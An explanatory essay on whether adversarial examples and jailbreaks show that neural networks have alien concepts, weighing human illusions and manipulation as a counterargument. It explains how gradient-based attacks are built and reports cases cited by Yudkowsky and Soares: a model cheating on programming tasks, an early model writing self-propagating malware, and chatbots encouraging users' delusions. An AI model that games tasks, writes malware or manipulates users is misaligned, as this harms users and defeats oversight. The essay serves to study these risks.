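# Human illusions and manipulation as a reply to the claim that neural networks have alien concepts

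## Why are adversarial examples taken as evidence that networks have alien concepts?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately chosen or altered to make a machine-learning system err, usually without changing the correct answer for people. In the best-known case, an image-recognition program labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for people to see. Some writers conclude that the program never learned the concept "panda", only something alien that coincides with it on ordinary photographs. A common reply is that people also misperceive things and fall for manipulation, so such errors show at most that the program's concepts are imperfect. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the attacks work and how they still affect current systems.

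### How an attacker builds one

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. It receives the picture as a list of numbers, three brightness values (red, green and blue) per pixel. The classifier is usually a neural network, which passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for each possible label. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, which engineers set by training. They run labelled pictures through the network, compute a "loss" that measures how wrong the answer is, and work out the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss.

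The attacker holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. As Zack M. Davis explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), the property that makes a network easy to train also makes it easy to attack, because the gradient shows which pixels to darken or lighten slightly to increase the loss.

The discovery dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and turned a random selection of correctly labelled pictures into "ostriches" for AlexNet, a leading network of the time. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe that needs a single step:

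x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, so every value moves up or down by ε. The panda comes from this paper. The network was GoogLeNet and ε was 0.007, roughly one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to any one value. Some attackers instead limit the total distance between the two pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that the one-step recipe is designed to be fast and doesn't find the smallest change that would work. A stronger version takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one,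 and clips the result to the budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that part of a network sums 150,528 values (a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels), each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01. Moving every value by 0.007 in the harmful direction shifts the total by about 10.5, while moving each by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts it by only about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this difference in two small networks that read handwritten digits. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

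An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the network's parameters, and so can compute the gradient, and black-box otherwise. One black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker builds an example on a network they have access to and tries it on the target. Of the examples that Szegedy and colleagues built on the larger of their two networks trained on digits, 20.3% also worked on the smaller one. Across all the pairs of six classifiers in that test, the figure ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Some examples also worked on networks trained on entirely different pictures. Transfer makes it hard to dismiss adversarial examples as accidental quirks of one badly trained network, which is why it matters to the argument about concepts. Davis compares the case to hastily written programs, which one wouldn't expect to have the same bug.

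The main defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and include them with their correct labels. This makes the model more robust, meaning that small perturbations change its answers less often. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit-recognition network got 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples wrong before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2%. The adversarially trained network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4%.

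### Current systems are still vulnerable

More than a decade of work has reduced the problem but not solved it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) compared the robust accuracy of 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and that a set of strong attacks, within the budget, fails to make it misclassify. With a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures had a robust accuracy of 0%, while a highly robust model reached about 71%. These figures are upper limits, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones fail.

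Vision-language models, which take pictures and answer in text, have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used many-step gradient attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision while the models answered questions about pictures. Both models lost accuracy, but Llama lost less despite starting from a lower score, so accuracy on unaltered pictures was a poor guide to robustness. Commercial models can also be fooled, even when attackers can't access their internals. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows models of the GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generation describing an altered panda as a dog. These illustrative cases show that black-box transfer to such models happens, but not how often.

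### The inference to alien concepts

The step from "this network fails on adversarial examples" to "its concepts differ in kind from people's" is older than its current popularity among writers on AI risk. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared them to a Potemkin village that looks sound until someone visits the wrong spot. Written out, the argument has this form:

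1. On ordinary inputs, the network's labels match people's.
2. A change that is irrelevant to the concept flips the network's label. The panda with its pixels shifted is still a panda.
3. A system that applied the concept would not change its answer because of an irrelevant change.
4. So the network's label follows something other than the concept, which happens to coincide with it on ordinary inputs.
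5. People neither share nor recognise that something, so it is alien.

The first premise is test accuracy. For the second, Goodfellow and colleagues don't rely only on people being unable to see the change. They also argue that an 8-bit image file discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller differences. This argument applies to the panda example but not to changes as large as 8/255, which the file does record. For those, only human judgement supports the claim that the change is irrelevant.

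The appeal to human fallibility challenges the third premise, since people also change their answers for bad reasons. The premise is also too strong as it stands. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues more carefully that adversarial attacks of this kind would be impossible if a network had learned all human concepts and only those. A network could therefore have some human concepts and some others, which he thinks likely. For instance, a typical sweater texture is good evidence of a sweater, though people don't rely on it. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) gave experimental support to the idea that networks use predictive features of this sort. On Freiesleben's view, the network in the panda example ranks its evidence wrongly. Even if some texture in the picture is typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it.

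Step 5 needs separate evidence, which the panda alone doesn't provide. A simple logistic regression, which only adds up weighted pixels, can tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and Goodfellow and colleagues raised that to 99% with a perturbation that has no visible relation to the difference between a 3 and a 7. It seems more natural to conclude that adding up many weak cues leaves any system open to this attack, whatever its concepts are, than that the regression has an alien concept of "3". In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi concludes that the boundaries along which people sort pictures are "nothing at all like" those of a deep network, but grants that any method that uses very many features may have the same vulnerability.

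Shalizi's second kind of evidence for the stronger conclusion was that other researchers had produced pictures that look like static or abstract patterns but that networks label, with over 99% confidence, as familiar objects. So besides reacting to changes too small for people to see, the networks gave the same label to pictures that look obviously different to people. Salvatore and colleagues have since measured how varied the pictures with a given label can be. They start from random noise, follow the gradient until a network is at least 90% confident of, say, "cat", and repeat this many times to map the set of pictures that the network classifies that way. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and an ordinary network's set of "cats" spreads out in about 3,060 independent directions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class spread out in roughly 10. Nearly all of the pictures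 in the network's set look like noise. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gave a similar result, and its set for "a photo of a bedroom" was no smaller than its set for a string of random letters.

This is much better evidence for step 5 than the panda is. However, the human side of the comparison includes only photographs, and people would also accept sketches, cartoons and badly degraded pictures as cats. The real gap must therefore be smaller than 3,060 against 10, though it is very unlikely to disappear.

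### Who argues this today, and to what end

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that informs the public about AI risk, argues in a 2026 post, *Reasons not to trust AI*, that AI systems have "alien concepts". Adversarial inputs are a main part of his case. He argues that AI systems are sensitive to features that people find incoherent or can't perceive, even when the systems otherwise seem to understand a concept, and that people generally can't predict how the systems will go wrong. He therefore criticizes judging AI systems by signs that work for people. For example, he argues that passing the bar exam is stronger evidence of legal competence in a human than in an AI system.

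Davis describes the worry that we think we have trained machines to recognise birds when they have instead learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace", which includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. He is more concerned about systems that score possible actions as good or bad than about mislabelled birds. Such a system could score nearly every natural case correctly and still fail badly when a powerful search looks for the highest-scoring action.

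Davis doesn't think the matter is settled, however. He quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted that gradient-based training would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, and that more computing power would not remove them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed instead that getting every small variation right takes a bigger network and more data than getting most pictures right, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis leans towards Christiano's view, partly because of an experiment in which images built to mislead robust models also swayed people. A robust accuracy of about 71% on ten classes of tiny pictures is slower progress than a reader of his essay might have hoped for, but it doesn't refute Christiano's guess, which was conditional on enough capacity and data.

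### Imperfect or alien

The dispute matters only if we should expect imperfect and alien concepts to behave differently. An imperfect concept picks out roughly what the human concept does, with errors that people would recognise as errors of the same kind. One case is Freiesleben's example of partial learning, in which a child can add positive numbers but struggles with negative ones. An alien concept agrees with the human one on ordinary cases but follows different features, so it departs from the human concept in ways people do not share.

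On these definitions, the kind of errors a network makes can separate the two, but its accuracy or the mere success of an attack can't. One test is to find the smallest change that flips a network's answer and ask people what the change looks like. For an ordinary network, it looks like faint static. For a robust digit classifier that Davis describes, the attack had to alter the strokes, for example by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and a person would misread the digit in the same way.

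Another test is to use the network's own confidence to generate pictures, as Salvatore and colleagues did, and ask whether people recognise them. The model with a robust accuracy of about 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but most of its other classes still came out as noise. Asking whether a network has alien concepts is therefore probably too coarse, because the same network can be close to people on "deer" and far from them on another class.

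*Concept Alignment* (2024) points out that even when a model's internal representations correspond to human concepts, the model may not use those concepts in a human-like way. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for crediting part of a network with a concept: the part must respond to instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction.

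Another interpretation is that adversarial images don't bear on concepts at all. A commenter under Krueger's post asked whether such failures come from alien concepts or from "differences in sensory processing architectures", adding that the second would be easier to fix and less worrying in the long run. Krueger called it a good point and said he knew of no research that framed the question that way. The design of vision-language models gives the idea some support. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model reasons from those numbers. The attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) targets only the encoder. If the encoder passes on the numbers for a dog, the language model's answer of "dog" may not be evidence about its concept of a panda, much as a person with a faulty hearing aid may misreport a word they understand.

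But the line between sensing and conceiving is hard to draw in these systems. GoogLeNet has no separate language model behind its vision, so it could only have a concept of a panda in the layers that the attack exploits. CLIP's picture encoder learned from captions, so its output already sorts pictures by meaning. A cleaner test would take a vision-language model that labels the altered panda a dog, and search just as hard for written descriptions that people read as a panda and the model does not. If that search kept failing, the encoder would be the likely source of the error. Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that language models have a comparable problem, with enormous numbers of gibberish word sequences that make any given next word highly probable.

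## How does human fallibility answer that inference, and how much would it prove?

The human-fallibility reply, that people also misperceive things and fall for manipulation, comes in three versions. The most modest is that such errors can't entail alien concepts, because people make them while having human concepts. A bolder version is that people and networks are fragile to a similar degree. The boldest is that our concepts serve us well enough despite our fragility, so the concepts a network learns may do so too.

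These claims are easy to confuse, but they need very different support. A single gullible person is enough for the counterexample, while showing parity requires measurements. Taking comfort also requires a reason to think that what has worked for people so far will keep working for powerful AI systems.

### The counterexample

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, stated the counterexample in a 2023 reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, though he was writing about values rather than pictures. (Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals and values that their makers intend.) He claimed that every person, however moral, would act badly given some sensory input, such as extreme pain, starvation or exhaustion. He didn't think that "the mere existence of such inputs" makes everyone unaligned. So alignment can't require perfect robustness, because no person would meet that standard.

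This reply seems logically sound. It defeats the version of the argument which says that irrelevant changes would never alter the answers of a system that really had a concept. A tired person can treat others unfairly without losing the concept of fairness.

But human fallibility only partly answers the inference. Human concepts are the concepts people have, so an error that nearly everyone makes can't show that people follow something alien to them. We have no such guarantee about a network's errors, which may come from alien concepts. In *Reasons not to trust AI*, Krueger warns against judging AI systems by signs that work for people for a similar reason, which is that people share an evolutionary history with one another but not with AI systems.

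### What the counterexample leaves standing

An observation can support a conclusion without entailing it. How much support it gives depends on how much more probable it is if the conclusion is true than if the conclusion is false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation | alien) / P(observation | imperfect)

The vertical bar means "given that the network's concepts are". All the probabilities that follow are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

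If a reader starts at even odds between alien and imperfect concepts, learning that some attack on the network exists should raise the probability of alien concepts only from 50% to about 52%. If the concepts are alien, an attack almost certainly exists, with a probability of, say, 0.99. If they are merely imperfect, an attack is still very likely, say 0.9, because an attacker can choose from an astronomical number of inputs and needs only one that works. The observation therefore multiplies the odds of alien concepts by just 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1. The human counterexample justifies the 0.9, because if systems with human concepts have weak spots, we should expect an imperfect copy to have them as well.

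The absence of any attack would have been far more informative. On the same numbers, it has a probability of 0.01 if the concepts are alien and 0.1 if they are imperfect, so it would have cut the probability of the alien hypothesis from 50% to 9%. More generally, if an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis, its absence has to lower it. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, complains in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that people worried about AI often ignore this. He says they treat the strange outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the shortage of similar incidents as evidence that it is easy.

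Suppose the reader also learns that attacks built on one network often work on other networks but hardly ever on people. We might put the probability of this pattern at 0.8 if the concepts are alien, because networks would then follow features that they share with each other and not with us. If the concepts are imperfect, we might put it at 0.3, because imperfect concepts by definition produce errthat people would recognise as errors of the same kind, so a fair number of attacks should fool people too. Both figures assume that attacks exist, which is why we can multiply the two ratios. The odds become 1.1 × 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.9 to 1, and the probability of alien concepts rises to 75%.

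So the counterexample greatly weakens the argument that networks have alien concepts because they make errors under attack. It barely weakens the argument based on errors that people don't make, so the dispute becomes about the pattern of the errors rather than their existence.

The observation about transfer is the less secure of the two. Attacks certainly transfer between networks, as the earliest experiments on handwritten digits showed, but whether they hardly ever work on people is disputed. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, says they carry over from image models to the human brain. If the effect on people is real but weak, a defender of imperfect concepts has less to explain, and 0.6 might be a fairer figure than 0.3. That would lower the probability of alien concepts from 75% to 59%.

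A third hypothesis is that networks and people differ in sensory processing, as the commenter under Krueger's post suspected. It also predicts that attacks will transfer between networks and not to people, because the networks take in pixels in similar ways. If this hypothesis gets the same likelihoods as alien concepts, and the reader starts with a probability of one third for each of the three, alien concepts and sensory differences each end up at about 43%, and imperfect concepts at about 15%. The evidence from transfer therefore counts heavily against imperfect concepts but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

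Starting odds matter as well, and people have reasons for very different ones. Krueger's point about shared evolutionary history favours a high initial probability of alien concepts. Carlsmith gives reasons for a lower one, at least for language models. Developers train them first on a vast amount of human writing, so they need some grasp of what people mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness" early on. Researchers who study the models' internals also often find representations that people can interpret, though he warns of serious selection effects in that evidence. With the original likelihoods, three readers would end up as follows:

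| Probability of alien concepts at the start | After learning that some attack exists | After also learning that attacks transfer between networks but hardly to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 52% | 75% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% |

The existence of attacks shouldn't much change the views of the sceptic, the undecided reader or the believer. The pattern of transfer should noticeably change the views of the sceptic and the undecided reader, but the sceptic and the believer would still disagree.

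### Similar fragility is not similar concepts

An experiment on monkeys supports the parity claim. The abstract of *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* reports that researchers directly attacked neurons in the animals' visual system and found a susceptibility "comparable in magnitude" to that of robust models.

Even taken at face value, this result shows only that neurons and specially hardened networks are equally robust. The inference to alien concepts usually starts from ordinary networks, which are far more fragile, so the result does not defend them against it.

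A more basic difficulty is that parity concerns the size of the change that causes an error, while the dispute over alien concepts concerns which errors occur and why. Even if people and networks were equally easy to mislead, they could still misclassify different pictures, choose different wrong labels and be misled by different features, so the network's concepts could still be alien.

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, raised a further doubt about the experiment. One was willing to bet that a monkey would get the picture right if it could look for more than 100 milliseconds. Another thought that neural networks resemble a person's split-second judgement more than a considered one. If so, the experiment compares a whole network with only the first stage of an animal's processing.

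However, the experiment might bear on the pattern of errors in a way that the parity claim doesn't mention. One altered picture of a dog made a monkey's neurons respond as though to a pressure gauge. A commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that the picture looks nothing like a pressure gauge to a human, and presumed that the attack would work only on that particular monkey. If exploits of a brain are this individual, a system can have ordinary concepts along with weak spots that others of its kind don't share. In that case 0.3 was too low a probability for "hardly ever works on people" under imperfect concepts, and the case for alien concepts weakens, though it doesn't disappear, because the networks' exploits do work on other networks. Nobody in the thread had tested the pictures on a second animal, so the commenter's presumption is unconfirmed.

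### Does human fragility give grounds for comfort?

The same thread contains the boldest version of the reply. Its author starts from the finding that a monkey's visual concepts of "dog" and "snake" are about as robust as those of an adversarially trained network. The author, who claims to be "just a big hairless monkey", then reasons that the cerebral cortex has much the same structure throughout, so a person's abstract concepts, such as "good" and "ethical", are probably about as robust as their visual ones. The author concludes that a machine could probably develop a concept of "good" at least as robust as the author's own.

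The step from vision to ethics is the weakest part of this argument. Similar brain tissue doesn't guarantee similar robustness. People recognise a dog in a fraction of a second, but they can take days to decide whether an act is good and can consult others, which could make the concept of "good" harder to exploit. However, people agree about goodness far less than they agree about dogs, so an attacker has more room to manipulate their judgments. The conclusion is also about what a machine could learn, and a machine's concept of "good" might be as robust as a person's and still be a different concept.

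Another comment in the thread draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, that robust value alignment is so hard that it ["doesn't even work on humans"](S5). The picture of the dog made the monkey's neurons respond more strongly than any real picture of a pressure gauge did. If a superintelligent system arranged someone's surroundings to get the strongest possible response from whatever part of their brain detects virtue, the result would feel extremely virtuous to that person but would not look virtuous to anyone else. On this view, human fragility is not reassuring, because copying human values faithfully would copy the vulnerability too. A reply in the thread adds that working out what people value would therefore not be enough to make a system safe.

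The commenter then asks whether a group would do better, for example if the system had to satisfy the median response of 100 people. That depends on how often an exploit that works on one person also works on others. An exploit that fools only one or two members barely moves the median, but one that targets a shared weakness can mislead the group, and the success of mass propaganda suggests that people do share weaknesses. The problem is worse for a committee of networks, because an attack on one network often works on the others.

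Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, extended the worry about human values by suggesting that explicit human reasoning has its own analogue of adversarial examples, in arguments that are "extremely persuasive but wrong". People have some protection because fast intuition and slow reasoning can check each other, and when they disagree a person feels confused and hesitates. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thought that this safeguard often works against human manipulators but was unlikely to withstand stronger optimisation. He offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases where human manipulators overcame this safeguard.

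A researcher who discussed this with Dai agreed on balance, but pointed out that human reasoning has worked in environments very far from the one in which people evolved, while adversarial examples make networks fail on pictures extremely close to the ones they trained on. That seems a fair objection to treating human reasoning and neural networks as equally fragile. The researcher also thought that people could leave the problem for later if safety work kept pace with AI capabilities. Dai replied that somebody should at least acknowledge that the problem exists and will need a solution.

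Sohl-Dickstein similarly describes targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest medium-term worries about AI, and he expects it to become more powerful as AI systems do. As an example, he says he sometimes finds that he has scrolled through Twitter for two hours under the influence of a simple algorithm that only rearranges existing posts. A system that could generate video, sound and text for one particular person would have many more ways to influence them.

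Pope answered the general worry by arguing that what matters is whether a system "navigates towards or away from inputs that break its value system". People don't want to be tortured into acting against their morals, and they take steps to avoid it. An AI system that knew about its own vulnerability could likewise take steps against attacks. Pope thought it much easier to build a system with a preference for avoiding attacks than one immune to all of them, and he suggested that ChatGPT and GPT-4 already had weak versions of this preference.

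This improves on the bare counterexample because it names a property that a network might have or lack. But one can steer away only from what one recognises. People can easily tell when they are in pain, starving or exhausted, but not when a brilliant argument is wrong or a picture has been altered too slightly for the eye to see. Even after adversarial training, the digit network of Goodfellow and colleagues was, on average, highly confident in its wrong answers, so its confidence was a poor signal to back away. Pope's evidence about ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came mostly from their answers when he asked them about such attacks, and developers train these systems to give agreeable answers.

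The comforting version of the reply is therefore weakest in its claim that human concepts are "good enough". They have been good enough against other humans, who have limited time, no access to their victims' neurons, and no way to try a million variations on the same person. That record is evidence of how human concepts do under mild pressure, but much weaker evidence of how people or networks would do against a stronger optimiser, which is the case that worries Dai. Human fragility makes it unreasonable to demand perfection from an AI system, but we can't infer from it what level of imperfection is safe.

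### Could alien concepts be reliable anyway?

Some writers think that much less depends on this dispute than the two sides suppose. Carlsmith grants that image models classify pictures in somewhat non-human ways, and that their adversarial examples show it. But he denies that this makes them too unreliable for real-world use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. A system that sorts pictures of cats has to get enough of them right, but it doesn't have to match human judgement on every picture, and people don't always agree with one another.

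Carlsmith thinks that aligning AI systems with alien motives might be similar. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that AI systems with a tangle of strange drives will end in catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts a version of this argument for a system that pursues its own long-term goals with enormous power, because extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal can leave a world that people would find worthless. But he thinks developers should aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, which would leave more room for error. The system would need to refuse those options on the inputs it actually receives, and it could do so with concepts quite unlike ours.

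He also thinks people look for alienness in the wrong place. He would compare the behaviour of the whole system with a person's, and ask whether it diverges in practice and in catastrophic ways. He doesn't think it is enough to show that the system's behaviour comes from a messy collection of heuristics, since human behaviour does too, or that the heuristics work differently from ours.

Carlsmith warns that alien motives make it harder for people to predict what a system will do in a new case. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to refuse power over people. If developers ever have to do so, he wants them to move away from it quickly.

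His comparison with image classifiers holds only if nothing searches for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier misreads one picture in a million. It will make about one error on a million ordinary pictures from a camera. A search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand that it misreads, and can then pick the most useful one. The error rate is the same in both cases, but it offers almost no protection against the search.

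Carlsmith describes how an AI system's own planning could amount to such a search. Suppose a system pursues a long-term goal and also has a motive not to lie. It will look for plans that achieve the goal without lying, as it understands lying. This tests the exact boundary of its concept, where an alien concept is most likely to differ from a human one. Carlsmith doesn't think more human-like concepts would remove the problem, because the same argument applies to a system with very nearly human ideals. Part of his answer is to limit the system's opportunities as well as its motives, so that fewer dangerous plans are available.

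### Yudkowsky and Soares on strange inputs, and a reply

Yudkowsky and Soares use such evidence in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website. They ask how anyone could tell an AI system that deeply wants to help from one with stranger drives that coincide with helpfulness only under typical conditions. Both systems would behave well in typical cases, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual ones. The argument has the same form as the inference to alien concepts, with drives in place of concepts.

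Their unusual cases include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trying to write self-propagating malware, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They also cite jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Skilled jailbreakers often find one within hours of a model's release.

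These inputs matter to Yudkowsky and Soares because they expect a more capable system to act in conditions unlike its training. They compare this to evolution, where prehistoric humans were fairly good at passing on their genes but their descendants invented birth control. Soares made the same argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that an AI that mostly does what people want in training may stop doing so altogether once it becomes more capable.

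Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject this evidence in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They argue that the listed behaviours are all distinctly human, since Hitler was human and so are most cheats and flatterers. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

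This is the strongest form of the human-fallibility reply, because it addresses the kind of error and not just the fact that errors occur. It works well for cheating and flattery, but Yudkowsky and Soares list other oddities that the essay doesn't discuss, and at least one looks different. They cite examples from Christoph Heilig, a researcher at the University of Munich, of tortured GPT-5 prose that other language models take for good human writing. If that holds up, the error carries over between models but not to human readers, which is the pattern that favoured alien concepts in the worked example. A handful of examples can't show how common the error is.

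Barnett and colleagues make a separate argument about jailbreaks. They accept that current AI systems act in alien ways on exotic, adversarial inputs, but deny that this tells us much about future superintelligent systems, because they see no reason to expect those systems to operate in environments that "select their inputs adversarially".

That would be wrong as a description of how people use AI today. Pope, who shares much of their optimism, assumed that some users would search for inputs that make a deployed model misbehave. Krueger describes a continuing contest between attackers who look for such inputs and developers who try to block them. But Barnett and colleagues are talking about whether an AI system would turn on humanity, and a user who tricks a chatbot into giving a recipe for a drug doesn't make that any more likely.

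A stronger objection is that training can select for a network's errors even when nobody intends to exploit them. The research nonprofit FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that exploitable systems would make a wide variety of alignment proposals fail. Even game-playing systems far better than any human, such as AlphaZero, have turned out to be highly vulnerable, so general progress may not fix the problem. If a developer trains one network to score well with another, the training favours whatever the scorer rates highly, including behaviour that it rates highly by mistake. Pope is right that a training process doesn't plot against its designers, but it can exploit errors without plotting, as did the one-step method that got a panda classified as a gibbon. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question, and it depends on how strongly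 the training optimises for the score and how often people check the results.

Barnett and colleagues' objection also conflates what an unusual input could cause with what it could reveal. Two hypotheses that agree on every ordinary case can be distinguished only by unusual cases, even if those never come up in use. Davis draws this distinction in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, where he says that engineers have practical reasons to want systems that can handle hostile inputs, but that adversarial examples also show how poorly we understand what we have built, even if we never meet an adversary. So jailbreaks could be good evidence that the model follows something strange, even if Barnett and colleagues are right that they are a poor forecast of catastrophe.

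Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have published a direct answer to the essay, though a LessWrong user reprinted it with objections in the text, as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. Their page is more cautious about this evidence than the essay suggests. They call language models noisy sources of evidence, and they say it would be a mistake to assume confidently that lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligence. That caution applies equally to the jailbreaks they cite and to examples of chatbots behaving well.

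A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay thought that alien preferences were a distraction. The commenter argued that people already differ in what they want, and that a single person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, probably for selfish reasons. If that is right, showing that a network's concepts are thoroughly human would not show that the network is safe.

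An example from Yudkowsky and Soares also separates the two questions. Chatbots have encouraged users' delusions over long conversations, though the same chatbots readily explain that doing so is harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as early evidence that a system can know what friendly behaviour is without behaving that way. They also allow that the chatbot may instead lose access to that knowledge six hours into a conversation. It would then be failing to apply a concept under unusual conditions, much like the tired people Pope began with.

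## Is a visual illusion the same kind of error as an adversarial example?

Visual illusions are the most familiar errors that people make under unusual conditions, so they are an obvious example for the human-fallibility reply. How well they support it depends on what people get wrong. An adversarial example typically changes the category that a network assigns to a picture, whereas most illusions don't change how people categorize what they see.

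### Three illusions

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length. One has arrowheads at both ends, with fins that fold back over the line, and the other has fins that splay outwards. The second line looks longer. The viewer misjudges a length but still sees two lines, so the illusion doesn't change how the viewer categorizes either object.

The checker shadow is a picture of a chequered board with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are exactly the same grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. The viewer misjudges a brightness, and again no category changes. Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. A comment under the LessWrong post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* points out that someone who asks whether the squares are the same colour could mean the picture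 or the scene it depicts. The squares match in the picture, but if the board were real and someone moved the cylinder away, they would obviously differ.

In the duck-rabbit, a drawing from an 1892 German magazine, the same lines can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. Here the viewer's category does change while the picture stays the same. But the viewer makes no error, because the drawing fits both animals.

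So none of the three illusions makes a viewer switch from a clearly right category to a clearly wrong one, as the altered panda image makes a network do. A few illusions come closer. In the Kanizsa triangle, people see a triangle that nobody drew, because separate fragments suggest its corners. In Pepper's ghost, an old stage trick, a reflection in a sheet of glass looks like a transparent figure on the stage.

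### Illusions as good guesses from weak evidence

Many vision scientists explain illusions as a side effect of sensible inference. The light reaching the eye is compatible with many scenes, so the visual system has to combine it with a prior, meaning an assumption about which scenes are common. *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) applies this explanation to motion, using a prior that favours slow speeds.

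If both the prior and the errors of measurement follow bell curves, and the prior is centred on zero, the best estimate is:

estimated speed = measured speed × P / (P + N)

P is the variance of the prior, which is large when fast motion is fairly common. N is the variance of the measurement error, which is large when the picture is faint or blurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 100 and an object's measured speed is 10 degrees of visual angle per second. In a sharp picture with N = 9, the estimate is 10 × 100/109, or about 9.2. In a faint picture with N = 100, it is 10 × 100/200, or 5, so the same object seems to move at half its measured speed.

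The rule that produces the illusion makes the observer in this example more accurate on average. Ignoring the prior and trusting the faint measurement would give an average squared error of 100. Using the prior reduces that to PN/(P + N), which is 50. The slow estimate is wrong for this object, but it comes from the rule with the lowest average squared error over all objects.

The same prior explains some errors in perceived direction. From an edge alone, people can tell only how fast it moves at right angles to itself. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so when a faint one slides sideways, the evidence hardly rules out a slower, diagonal motion. People see it move diagonally. If the rhombus has high contrast, they see it move sideways.

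One could defend networks in a similar way. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks use features that do predict the labels, then the wrong answer about the panda also comes from a rule that usually works. However, the motion illusion fades as the evidence improves, while the network gets the altered panda wrong even though the picture is sharp and still contains all the evidence for a panda. This contrast doesn't hold for every illusion. The checker shadow illusion works even in sharp pictures, because sharpness doesn't help the viewer work out how much of the grey comes from paint and how much from shadow.

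### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, deny that people have adversarial examples at all. They take the definition that researchers use for networks and apply it to people. Let f be whatever does the classifying, and let i be an image with the true label l, which f gets right, so that f(i) = l. An untargeted adversarial example is an image i + δ for which:

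f(i + δ) ≠ l and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

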